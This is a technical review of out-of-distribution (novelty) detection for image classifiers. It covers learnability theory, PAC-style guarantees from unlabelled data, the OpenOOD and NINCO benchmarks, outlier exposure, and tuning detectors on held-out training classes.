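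If every pair is possible, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the class offers no choice about which inputs to flag. The reason is overlap. Some people with COVID-19 have a normal chest X-ray, so the same image could come from a patient with the new disease or from a healthy person. Fang and colleagues express the problem as a condition that learnable detection must satisfy:

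$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here *h* is a detector, $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on novel ones, and $R^{\alpha}$ its error on a mixture in which a share α of inputs is novel. "Inf" means the lowest error that any detector in the class can approach. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on novel inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. When familiar and novel inputs overlap, no single detector can avoid both kinds of error, so the left-hand side is above zero. The best compromise also depends on how common novel inputs are, which can't be learned from familiar data.

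Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the available detectors have a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many patterns they can fit), at least one of them flags any given input, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. Ordinary neural networks with continuous inputs meet all three conditions. In supervised learning, by contrast, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible.

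The main results for error rates are as follows:

| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Can a detector learn? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No overlap, infinitely many possible inputs | Not with an ordinary neural network |
| No overlap, finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a large enough network |
| Finitely many familiar distributions, in a bounded space | Only if one detector can be nearly the best on familiar inputs and on every possible novel distribution at once |
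| Familiar and novel inputs together cover the whole space fairly evenly | Yes, if a suitably limited class contains a perfect detector |
| A gap of more than some fixed distance τ | Yes, with a suitable class of detectors and a closed, bounded space |

Some of these conditions are easier to meet in theory than in practice. For example, the number of digital images is finite, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10. If the only assumption is that familiar and novel images don't overlap, an image missing from the training data could be familiar or novel. A detector would in effect have to be trained on most of the familiar images it will ever receive.

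The theorem doesn't apply when the novel inputs are all of one narrow kind, because they don't meet the even-coverage condition. If a car's only novel inputs were Onewheel riders, for example, most of the space outside the familiar inputs would be empty.

The gap is the most practical of these assumptions, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a detector that uses it. The detector accepts an input only if no novel distribution consistent with the assumptions and the training data could have produced it. If the gap is more than τ, it accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. This is the nearest-example score from Dietterich's talk with the threshold set at τ. The detector never misses a novelty, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples cover more of the region where familiar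 inputs occur.

They also prove that a detector can learn without a gap if familiar and novel inputs don't overlap and the density of one of them varies smoothly. Under either assumption, if the familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size, a designer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. Otherwise, the algorithm will eventually have enough examples, but nobody can say beforehand how many it will need at most.

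None of this requires an example of a novelty, but the designer has to know τ. To measure the gap between Onewheel riders and pedestrians in a network's features, the designer would need pictures of Onewheel riders. The designer could guess a small τ to be safe, but would then need more familiar data to keep false alarms down. If the guess is still too large, the detector is no longer guaranteed to catch every novelty.

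### A guarantee from unlabelled data

Even unlabelled data from the place of use can replace some of these assumptions. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) developed a method with the stream insects in mind, described in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees of this kind. The method needs a clean sample of familiar inputs, an unlabelled sample that mixes familiar and novel inputs, and an upper bound on α, the share of the mixed sample that is novel.

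Let *F* be the share of scores at or below a given threshold. For novel inputs, *F* is the miss rate. The mixed sample consists of familiar and novel inputs in the proportions 1 − α and α, so

$$F_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)F_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha F_{\text{novel}}$$

Rearranging gives the miss rate from quantities that a designer can measure or estimate:

$$F_{\text{novel}} = \frac{F_{\text{mix}} - (1-\alpha)F_{\text{familiar}}}{\alpha}$$

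Suppose that 3% of familiar inputs and 12% of mixed inputs exceed the threshold, and that α is 0.10. Then $F_{\text{familiar}}$ is 0.97 and $F_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.88:

$$F_{\text{novel}} = \frac{0.88 - 0.90 \times 0.97}{0.10} = 0.07$$

The detector raises 120 alarms on a mix of 900 familiar inputs and 100 novel ones. The familiar inputs should account for 27 of these alarms, so the other 93 must come from the novel inputs. The detector therefore catches 93% of novel inputs, although nobody knows which inputs are novel.

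If the designer sets α at 0.20 instead, the same data give

$$F_{\text{novel}} = \frac{0.88 - 0.80 \times 0.97}{0.20} = 0.52$$

The detector now appears to catch only 48% of novel inputs. To reach a target of 95%, the designer would lower the threshold much further than necessary. This is safe, because a lower threshold can only catch more novelties, but it also raises more false alarms. Writing the formula another way makes the effect of α clearer:

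$$F_{\text{novel}} = F_{\text{familiar}} - \frac{F_{\text{familiar}} - F_{\text{mix}}}{\alpha}$$

If the mixed sample sets off at least as many alarms as the familiar one at every threshold, a larger α gives a higher estimated miss rate. Liu and colleagues call a detector with this property admissible and expect most reasonable detectors to have it.

Underestimating α is dangerous. If the true share is 0.10 but the designer uses 0.095, the estimated miss rate falls from 7% to about 2%. Liu and colleagues suggest basing the bound on α on expert knowledge, earlier data or an inspection of part of the sample, but they had not found a way to compute a bound guaranteed to be high enough.

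A generous bound can cause many more false alarms, though. In tests on six standard datasets, overstating α by at most one percentage point raised the share of novelties caught by 1 to 5 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points.

#### How much data the guarantee needs

The division by α magnifies sampling errors. If 110 of the 1,000 mixed inputs had set off the alarm instead of 120, the estimated miss rate would have been 17% instead of 7%. The guarantee therefore needs large samples. With *n* inputs in each of the two samples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

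$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

Here ε is the extra miss rate the designer allows for sampling error. Suppose the designer aims for a 5% miss rate, sets ε to 5 percentage points and wants 95% confidence. The formula then requires about 315,000 inputs in each sample if α is 0.10, and about 35 million if α is 0.01.

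The formula is pessimistic. In simulations where 10% of the mixed inputs were novel, Liu and colleagues aimed to catch 98% of the novel inputs. They caught 97.5% on average with samples of 10,000 and 90.7% with samples of 100. When only 1% were novel, they caught 93.2% with the larger samples and 71.0% with the smaller ones. The method seems practical for a kicknet in which perhaps a tenth of the insects are unlisted, but much less so for a car that encounters one new kind of object in a million frames.

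#### When later novelties differ

The guarantee assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, although their share of all inputs can change. Suppose a new species makes up half of next year's novel insects, and the detector flags only 30% of its specimens. If the detector still catches 93% of the other novel insects, its overall detection rate drops to about 62%. This drop can't be predicted from last year's sample because the new species wasn't in it.

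The method also assumes that familiar inputs in the field have the same scores as the clean sample. If the detector raised alarms on 6% of familiar inputs in the field instead of 3%, 54 of the 120 alarms would be false, and it would be catching only 66 of the 100 novelties. The formula would still give a detection rate of 93%. Such an increase in false alarms could easily happen in a hospital when the mix of other patients changes, as it did in March 2020.

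The designer can collect a new mixed sample only after the change has happened. Even with a new sample, the guarantee covers a share of inputs rather than a share of kinds, so the missed 7% could include every specimen of one species. Liu and colleagues also exclude adversaries, who can choose new inputs because the detector accepts them.

### What a network's features leave out

The guarantee holds even if the score separates novel inputs from familiar ones poorly, but the method is then less useful because it raises more false alarms. If novel and familiar inputs have the same distribution of scores, catching 95% of the novel ones means flagging 95% of the familiar ones too.

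Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such a score should not come from a classifier, because a classifier's features mainly serve to separate the known classes, as Garrepalli also pointed out. They trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified those with 95% accuracy. When they scored pictures of dogs by Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats.

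Three classes are very few, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The novelties were other ImageNet categories, photographs of textures, and iNaturalist pictures of plants and animals. Like Garrepalli, they trained an oracle. Theirs was linear, meaning that it scored an image by a weighted sum of its features. The oracle still made errors on held-out images, especially in the harder datasets.

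The experiment shows that a simple detector would often fail even with labelled examples of the novelty. But the paper goes too far in calling the oracle's error irreducible for any method that uses the same features, because a nonlinear oracle might find differences that a weighted sum misses.

#### Choosing the right features

A second experiment tested whether the Mahalanobis distance fails because it includes irrelevant features. Li and colleagues computed principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, from familiar and novel images together. They kept the number of components that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

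With one of the vision transformers, the 32 components that improved detection of the other ImageNet categories worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist pictures. Tuning a detector on one stand-in for novelty may therefore make it worse at detecting the next real novelty. Zhang and colleagues prove that such trade-offs must exist somewhere, and this one occurs among ordinary photographs.

Adding an "anything else" class has a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. (Training a classifier to be uncertain about borrowed images, known as outlier exposure, also depends on which images the designer borrows.)

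#### Uncertainty about the label

Many scores rely on the classifier's uncertainty instead of distances between features. But a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input, such as a photograph with several known objects in it. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with novel ImageNet categories, the AUROC was only around 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about a novel input. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

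Measuring disagreement among several networks doesn't remove this confusion. The disagreement reflects uncertainty about which network is right, and it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data the networks would agree, even though the world would contain just as many novel things. In a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a method based on this uncertainty got worse at detecting novel inputs as its familiar training data grew.

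### Whether a generative model avoids the problem

A generative model estimates how probable an input is among familiar ones, which sounds closer to what a novelty detector needs. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel are

$$\frac{P(\text{novel} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only the denominator, $p_{\text{familiar}}(x)$. The numerator depends on what future novelties look like, and no amount of familiar data contains that information.

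Li and colleagues illustrate this with numbers in place of images. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates numbers as less familiar the further they are from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far below 0 is completely wrong about the familiar inputs, but it rates larger numbers as less familiar and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the novel inputs happen to be larger than the familiar ones. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the perfect model's would stay at 0.86.

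The same conflict appeared in experiments with real networks. Deliberately worsening the fit of a set of bell curves to ImageNet features steadily improved detection of other ImageNet categories. For models trained on celebrity faces, a better fit didn't consistently improve detection of CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, did reasonably well on iNaturalist pictures but failed badly on textures.

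Novelty detection also depends on the level of detail a model learns. For example, a collection might have equal numbers of dog and cat pictures but cover 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the frequency of every breed rates an ordinary dog as far less familiar than an ordinary cat. Modeling only "dog" and "cat" would be better for detecting other animals. But someone has to choose the level of detail, and the right choice depends on which differences should count as novel.

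A common alternative is to test whether an input is typical rather than probable. In a high-dimensional bell curve centred at zero, the most probable point is the centre, but almost every sample lies some distance from it. A test based on that distance would flag the centre as unusual, but a test based on the average of the coordinates would not, because the coordinates of a sample also average close to zero. Li and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one test over the other.

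Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about generative models because they attribute the house-number failure to estimation error. The two papers' conclusions are more compatible than they seem. If familiar and novel inputs can't overlap, a perfect generative model would work, as Zhang and colleagues say. But the bell curves do overlap, and so do the X-rays of healthy people and some COVID-19 patients. Better estimation of the familiar distribution can't determine whether an overlapping input is familiar or novel.

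Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should flag a change or cope with it. An X-ray classifier should usually keep working when a hospital buys a new scanner, and flagging every image from that scanner would help little. For new kinds of input, they favour training on many more classes, and using an "anything else" class only when its examples represent what the system will meet. They doubt that this is realistic for driving, where novelties differ each time. They also call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This goal seems right, but any such method needs the missing numerator, and therefore some assumption about future novelties.

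### Whether nature produces the hard cases

An engineer might object that these theorems matter little because they cover every possible novelty, including distributions constructed to defeat a particular score, whereas new diseases and vehicles are not designed to defeat one. Garov and Chaudhuri make a version of this argument. They note that detectors work reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theory, and suggest that real data may have helpful properties such as gaps and smoothness.

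Some evidence suggests that novelties have something in common. Training on 68 rare skin conditions helped Roy and colleagues detect 65 others. Larger networks also help. In Li and colleagues' tests on other ImageNet categories, the FPR95 of maximum-logit scoring was 84.6% with a small network and 44.8% with a very large one trained on images from across the internet. This partly answers the National Academies committee's question about whether huge collections of unrelated images reduce the risk.

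However, some of the improvement may come from networks having already seen similar inputs in training. Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in detection among networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which included the categories used as novelties in the test. A network trained on much of the internet may also have seen many of the things in a benchmark.

Hard cases also occur in practice. A network trained to recognize cats failed to flag dogs as novel, and networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes could barely distinguish striped surfaces from familiar images, at least when novelty was scored by the classifier's uncertainty. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared several well-known methods on 16 pairs of familiar and novel datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. That comparison is now old, but it used existing datasets that nobody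 had built to defeat a particular score.

The engineer's reply is therefore a good reason not to expect the worst case, but the engineer can't use it to estimate how often a detector will miss the next novelty. That requires knowing what naturally occurring novelties are like, for instance how far they lie from familiar inputs, and the only evidence available beforehand comes from stand-ins for them. Garov and Chaudhuri allow that the benchmarks may have the helpful properties. If so, detectors may do well partly because of which datasets researchers choose to treat as novel.

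## Borrowing other image datasets as the unknown

Most published scores for novelty detectors come from a test that is easy to set up. Researchers train a classifier on one image dataset, then mix that dataset's test images with images from another dataset, which they count as novel. For a classifier trained on the ten classes of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, the novel images might be photographs of house numbers, textures or landscapes. Researchers can train on all ten classes, so the classifier they test covers the same classes as a released version would.

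Papers usually report AUROC and FPR95. Some count familiar inputs as the positives in FPR95, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count novelties. Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that set off a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of novelties. For the earlier example of three familiar inputs and two novel ones, this gives 33% instead of 50%, so readers can't compare FPR95 across papers without checking which inputs each paper counts as positives.

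Images from another collection also differ from familiar ones in more than their subject. Yang and colleagues call a change in the classes semantic shift and a change in how the images look covariate shift. House numbers are a new class to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but the photographs may also differ in sharpness or framing, and a detector can score well by picking up either difference. Zhang, Yang and colleagues left two of the older test sets out of their benchmark because obvious image artefacts made detection trivial.

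### OpenOOD's near and far novelties

OpenOOD is a software platform that lets researchers run about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. It has separate benchmarks for near novelties, which closely resemble familiar inputs, and far novelties, which clearly differ from them.

For CIFAR-10, the near novelties are photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with the familiar classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, so differences in image processing give a detector little help in telling them apart.

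When ImageNet is the familiar data, its 1,000 classes cover so much that it is harder to define "near" by meaning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead classed datasets as near if detectors found them difficult. The near group is SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and a smaller set called NINCO. The far group consists of plant photographs from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied set called OpenImage-O. Because the datasets were grouped by difficulty, part of the gap between near and far scores on ImageNet comes from the grouping itself.

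The table gives AUROCs for six scores. KNN measures the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example in feature space. ReAct caps unusually large feature activations before scoring, and ASH removes the small ones.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
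| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the best of the six detectors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. A developer choosing by CIFAR-10 scores would pick KNN, which ranks fifth of the six on ImageNet's near novelties. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found no single best method across all 40 they tested.

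Detection on ImageNet has also improved mostly on the easy cases. Replacing maximum softmax, the oldest score in the table, with ASH adds about 10 points on far novelties but only 2 on near ones. Training with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each image, brings ASH to 0.822 on near novelties.

More recent figures for the same network are similar. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) report results for five detectors, one of them published in 2025, and the highest near score is still 0.782. Li and colleagues found that larger networks trained on more images do better, so these scores are useful for comparing detectors but don't show the best possible performance.

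OpenOOD also has a stricter test, in which corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes count as familiar. If dogs are a known class, for example, the detector should treat a blurry picture of a dog as familiar. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that this test is a significant challenge for every current method, which suggests that many detectors respond to an image's style as well as its subject.

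### Outlier exposure

Borrowed images can also be used in training. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large, varied collection of unrelated images. These images need no labels, unlike the images of rare skin conditions that Roy and colleagues used.

Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to class *c*, out of *k* classes. Training minimises

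$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\ln f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{borrowed}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \ln f_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the correct class *y* of a familiar image. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all *k* classes for a borrowed image $x'$. Suppose a network with ten classes is given a picture of a guitar and assigns a probability of 0.91 to "truck" and 0.01 to each other class. The second term is then about 4.15 before weighting, while an even spread of 0.1 each would reduce it to 2.30. After training on enough borrowed images, a low maximum probability becomes a better sign that an image belongs to none of the ten classes.

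For classifiers of small images, Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. For larger images they used ImageNet's full set of about 22,000 classes, minus the images in the standard 1,000-class version. They set λ at 0.5 for all the image experiments, using validation novelties separate from the test ones. Each classifier then faced all its test novelties without further adjustment:

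| Familiar data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The false alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of novelties. The score before and after is the maximum softmax probability.

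These are large gains, and some are on novelties quite unlike the borrowed pictures. The house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as its outliers, but it also got better at flagging emojis, with false alarms falling from 11.4% to 0.3%. The method also worked on text. Using Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised a film-review classifier's AUROC from 0.616 to 0.893, and books from Project Gutenberg worked about equally well.

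#### Which outliers help

The choice of outliers still mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to familiar images and used those as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, while real borrowed photographs raised it to 0.972.

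The variety of the outlier images mattered more than their number. A sample of 50,000 images from the 80 million worked nearly as well as a much larger one. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but they show only ten kinds of thing, and using them as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from increasing numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more of a detector's alarms are genuine, was 0.785 with 10 classes, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50. Adding more classes after that barely helped.

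The most optimistic claim about outliers, associated with Ruff, Liznerski and their colleagues, is that a few are enough. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reduces the number to few, one and zero images. A few may well be enough when a rough cue separates the familiar from everything else. But a model can learn from them only the differences they contain, and the CIFAR-100 result shows that even 50,000 images can contain too few. The levelling off at about 30 classes doesn't settle the matter either, because it was measured on a fixed group of test datasets. Detecting a new disease or vehicle might depend on a difference that none of those datasets tests.

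The test novelties also may not have been entirely new. Removing CIFAR's images from 80 Million Tiny Images removes only those particular pictures, so when CIFAR-100 served as a test novelty, the borrowed collection probably still contained other photographs of many of its classes.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues closed that gap by requiring that no class appear in both the training outliers and the test novelties. They admit that OpenOOD's first version broke this rule, which silently turned some tests into ordinary classification. For the CIFAR benchmarks they borrowed 597 ImageNet classes, and for the 200-class version of ImageNet they borrowed the other 800 classes:

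| Familiar data | Near, without exposure | Near, with | Far, without exposure | Far, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.890 |

Outlier exposure still helps on CIFAR when the training outliers and test novelties have no classes in common, which is good evidence that it generalises to unseen kinds. However, the borrowed images and one of the near-novelty test sets both come from ImageNet, which may account for part of the gain. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, outlier exposure improves detection of near novelties by 1.5 points but worsens detection of far ones by 1.1. Other methods that train on outliers did worse. UDG, for example, lowered the classifier's accuracy on the 200 classes from 86% to 68% and also made detection worse.

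Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on all 1,000 ImageNet classes in their comparison because they had trouble finding training images that didn't overlap with the test novelties. Finding unknown images in other datasets gets harder as a system learns to recognize more classes.

### Tuning on one unknown and testing on another

Even a detector trained only on familiar data usually has settings to adjust, such as the cap in ReAct or the *k* in KNN. Several well-known early papers tuned these settings on the same novelties they used for testing. If a detector is tuned and tested on house numbers, the results may show only that its settings suit those images.

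In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) object that the outliers used in training may have a different distribution from those encountered in use. This makes novelty detection unlike ordinary supervised learning, so their OD-test uses three datasets: one as the familiar data, a second as the outliers for tuning, and a third as the outliers for testing.

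The result of one such test depends on which pair of outlier datasets the researcher picks, so it helps to rotate them. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) does this for four methods. It tunes each method on one outlier dataset at a time and reports the average score over all the others and over five trained networks. With six outlier datasets, this would give six averages, each over five test sets, and the averages would vary widely for a method that needs a lucky tuning set.

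OpenOOD also separates tuning novelties from test novelties, but the two often come from the same collection, so tuning uses a sample that a developer preparing for real novelties would not have. The CIFAR benchmarks use 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for tuning, from 20 classes kept out of the test, and the rest of Tiny ImageNet as a near test set. The ImageNet benchmarks use 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for tuning and the rest as a far test set.

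Mondal and colleagues, at the aerospace company RTX and at Yale, tuned several leading detectors on different OpenOOD tuning sets and tested each version on the same novelties, using two networks. The error rates varied with the tuning set enough to change the ranking of the detectors. So when a paper reports that its detector beats another, the result may depend on a tuning set that readers hardly notice.

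### Tuning on held-out training classes

Mondal and colleagues' remedy is to do without borrowed novelties and make the tuning set from the training data. The procedure is the held-out-class protocol with an extra step, in which the settings move from the reduced classifiers to the full one:

1. Choose *M* training classes at random and treat them as novel.
2. Train a copy of the classifier on the remaining classes. Repeat with other random choices of the same size.
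3. For each copy, draw several balanced samples of known and held-out images.
4. Search for the detector settings with the highest average AUROC over all the samples and all the copies.
5. Repeat for several values of *M*, score each result on freshly drawn samples, and keep the *M* with the best average.
6. Use the resulting settings with the original classifier, which has trained on every class.

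With *N* copies and *S* samples for each, the search in the fourth step is for

$$\phi^*_M = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\text{AUROC}(\phi;\, i, j)$$

where φ stands for the detector's settings. As in the ordinary protocol, averaging keeps a single easy or hard split from deciding the result.

For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried holding out one to five of the ten classes, with ten random selections of classes for each number, so they trained 50 networks. For the full ImageNet, they held out 50 to 300 classes, with five random selections for each number. If *M*, the number of held-out classes, is too small, the detector gets little information about what novelties look like. If *M* is too large, the reduced network differs too much from the one that will be used. They only need settings that work well for the reduced networks to work well for the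 full one, which is more plausible than the two having the same error rate.

#### Results with five detectors

They compared held-out classes with two other ways of tuning without borrowed data. One uses images of random noise as the novelties. The other uses familiar images with adversarial perturbations, tiny changes calculated to increase the classifier's error.

Held-out classes were most useful for detectors with several settings. PLF, an earlier method from Mondal and two colleagues, reshapes a network's features using seven settings. When CIFAR-100 was familiar and handwritten digits were novel, PLF scored 0.518 after tuning on noise, 0.766 after tuning on perturbed images and 0.787 after tuning on held-out classes. Held-out classes gave PLF its best result in ten of the 12 CIFAR tests, and did the same for VRA, which has three settings.

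For the three detectors with one setting, no way of tuning was consistently best, presumably because a single setting gives little room to overfit. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, ASH did best on all five test sets after tuning on perturbed images. According to the paper's text, tuning on held-out classes was best for PLF on all five test sets for the full ImageNet with the larger of two networks, but the table shows this for only three. Tuning on noise was better for textures (0.954 versus 0.903) and marginally better for OpenImage-O.

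A harder comparison is with OpenOOD's own tuning images. These are the AUROCs on the full ImageNet:

| Detector | Settings | Near, OpenOOD tuning | Near, held-out classes | Far, OpenOOD tuning | Far, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.937 | 0.926 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| KNN | 1 | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.902 | 0.899 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.778 | 0.753 | 0.949 | 0.919 |
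| PLF | 7 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.953 | 0.919 |

Mondal and colleagues call the two ways of tuning generally comparable. That is fair for the detectors with one setting, but PLF and VRA each lost about 3 points on far novelties. On the 200-class version, all five detectors again did worse on far novelties, but four did slightly better on near ones. The comparison favours OpenOOD's tuning images because they come from the same collection as one of the far test sets.

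#### Whether held-out classes lie near the right boundary

The method relies on what Mondal and colleagues acknowledge is a conjecture. Held-out classes come from the same dataset as the known classes, so they should lie close to the known data in the network's feature space. A detector that learns to separate the two should have found the true boundary of the known data, and should then easily detect anything further away.

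The results fit the first half of this better than the second. If the detectors had found the true boundary, tuning on held-out classes should not have made them worse at detecting far novelties, but on ImageNet it did every time. Similarly, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, detection of the hardest novelties improved but detection of noise got slightly worse. Li and colleagues' vision transformer also needed different features for near and far novelties. Novelties that are further out may therefore often differ in other respects than near ones do, and a boundary fitted against held-out cats and ships may not be in the right place for textures.

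The way the method chooses *M*, the number of held-out classes, shows a small sign of the same problem. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues report results for ASH and PLF with 10 held-out classes. Of the four numbers they tried, 10 gave both detectors their lowest average AUROC on the real test novelties. The choice of *M* made little difference overall, and 10 scored less than one point below the best value, but success on held-out classes was still a poor guide to which value would work best on other datasets.

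The method is better than tuning a flexible detector on noise, and the only extra thing a developer needs is time to train the additional networks. Each experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation, but Mondal and colleagues warn that the extra training could be impractical for large language models. The method also can't supply a kind of variation that is absent from the training data, such as darkness when every photograph was taken in daylight.

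### Familiar objects in the novel test set

All these comparisons rely on the borrowed images being novel, which is easy to get wrong with 1,000 familiar classes. Someone who picks a photograph for its texture or scenery may not notice that it also shows a chair or a dog.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf et al., 2023) found familiar objects in the test sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that in some sets, more than half of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but the benchmark counts it as a miss.

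Familiar objects in a supposedly novel test set can distort scores badly. Suppose 500 of the set's 1,000 images show familiar objects, and a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and catches 80% of novel ones. It accepts 475 of the mislabelled images and 100 of the truly novel ones, so its reported miss rate is 57.5% instead of 20%. If its AUROC on truly novel images is 0.90, the reported figure will be about 0.70, because the detector can't distinguish the mislabelled half from other familiar images, and that half contributes an AUROC of 0.5. Worse, if the mislabelled images include dogs, a detector would get credit for wrongly flagging dogs as novel.

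Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement. It has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and they inspected every image by hand to confirm that it contained no familiar object. They also cleaned up subsets of the older test sets. With the familiar objects gone, many detectors worked better than researchers had thought. But most were not reliable with every classifier, and many combinations of detector and classifier failed even simple checks.

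Checking by hand is slow, which limits the number of kinds a dataset can include. Counted by kind, NINCO is a sample of 64, so a detector that missed none of its classes could still miss up to about 5% of the kinds in whatever pool they represent. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. A detector that missed none of those classes would have a bound of about 0.5%. For both datasets, the pool contains only things that somebody had photographed, named and compared with a list of 1,000 others.

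### A trained class labelled as novel

Balachandran, an independent researcher, found a different error by accident while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a network in 25 ways and records how much the network's representation of a document changes. Memos were meant to be the novel class. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 that guessing would give.

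A score that low means the detector is consistently ranking novel inputs as more familiar than the familiar ones. In this case the detector was right to treat the memos as familiar. They were wrongly labeled as novel, since the network had trained on memos and the detector's model of the familiar also included them. The person building the test had wanted a novel class that closely resembled the familiar ones, so they picked an existing class but forgot to remove it from the training data.

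Balachandran corrected this in two ways. Replacing memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, raised the AUROC to 0.936 without retraining. Removing memos from the training data and retraining the network raised the score on memos to 0.911. Across documents and text, Balachandran retrained 35 models with a class left out, and none scored as far below chance.

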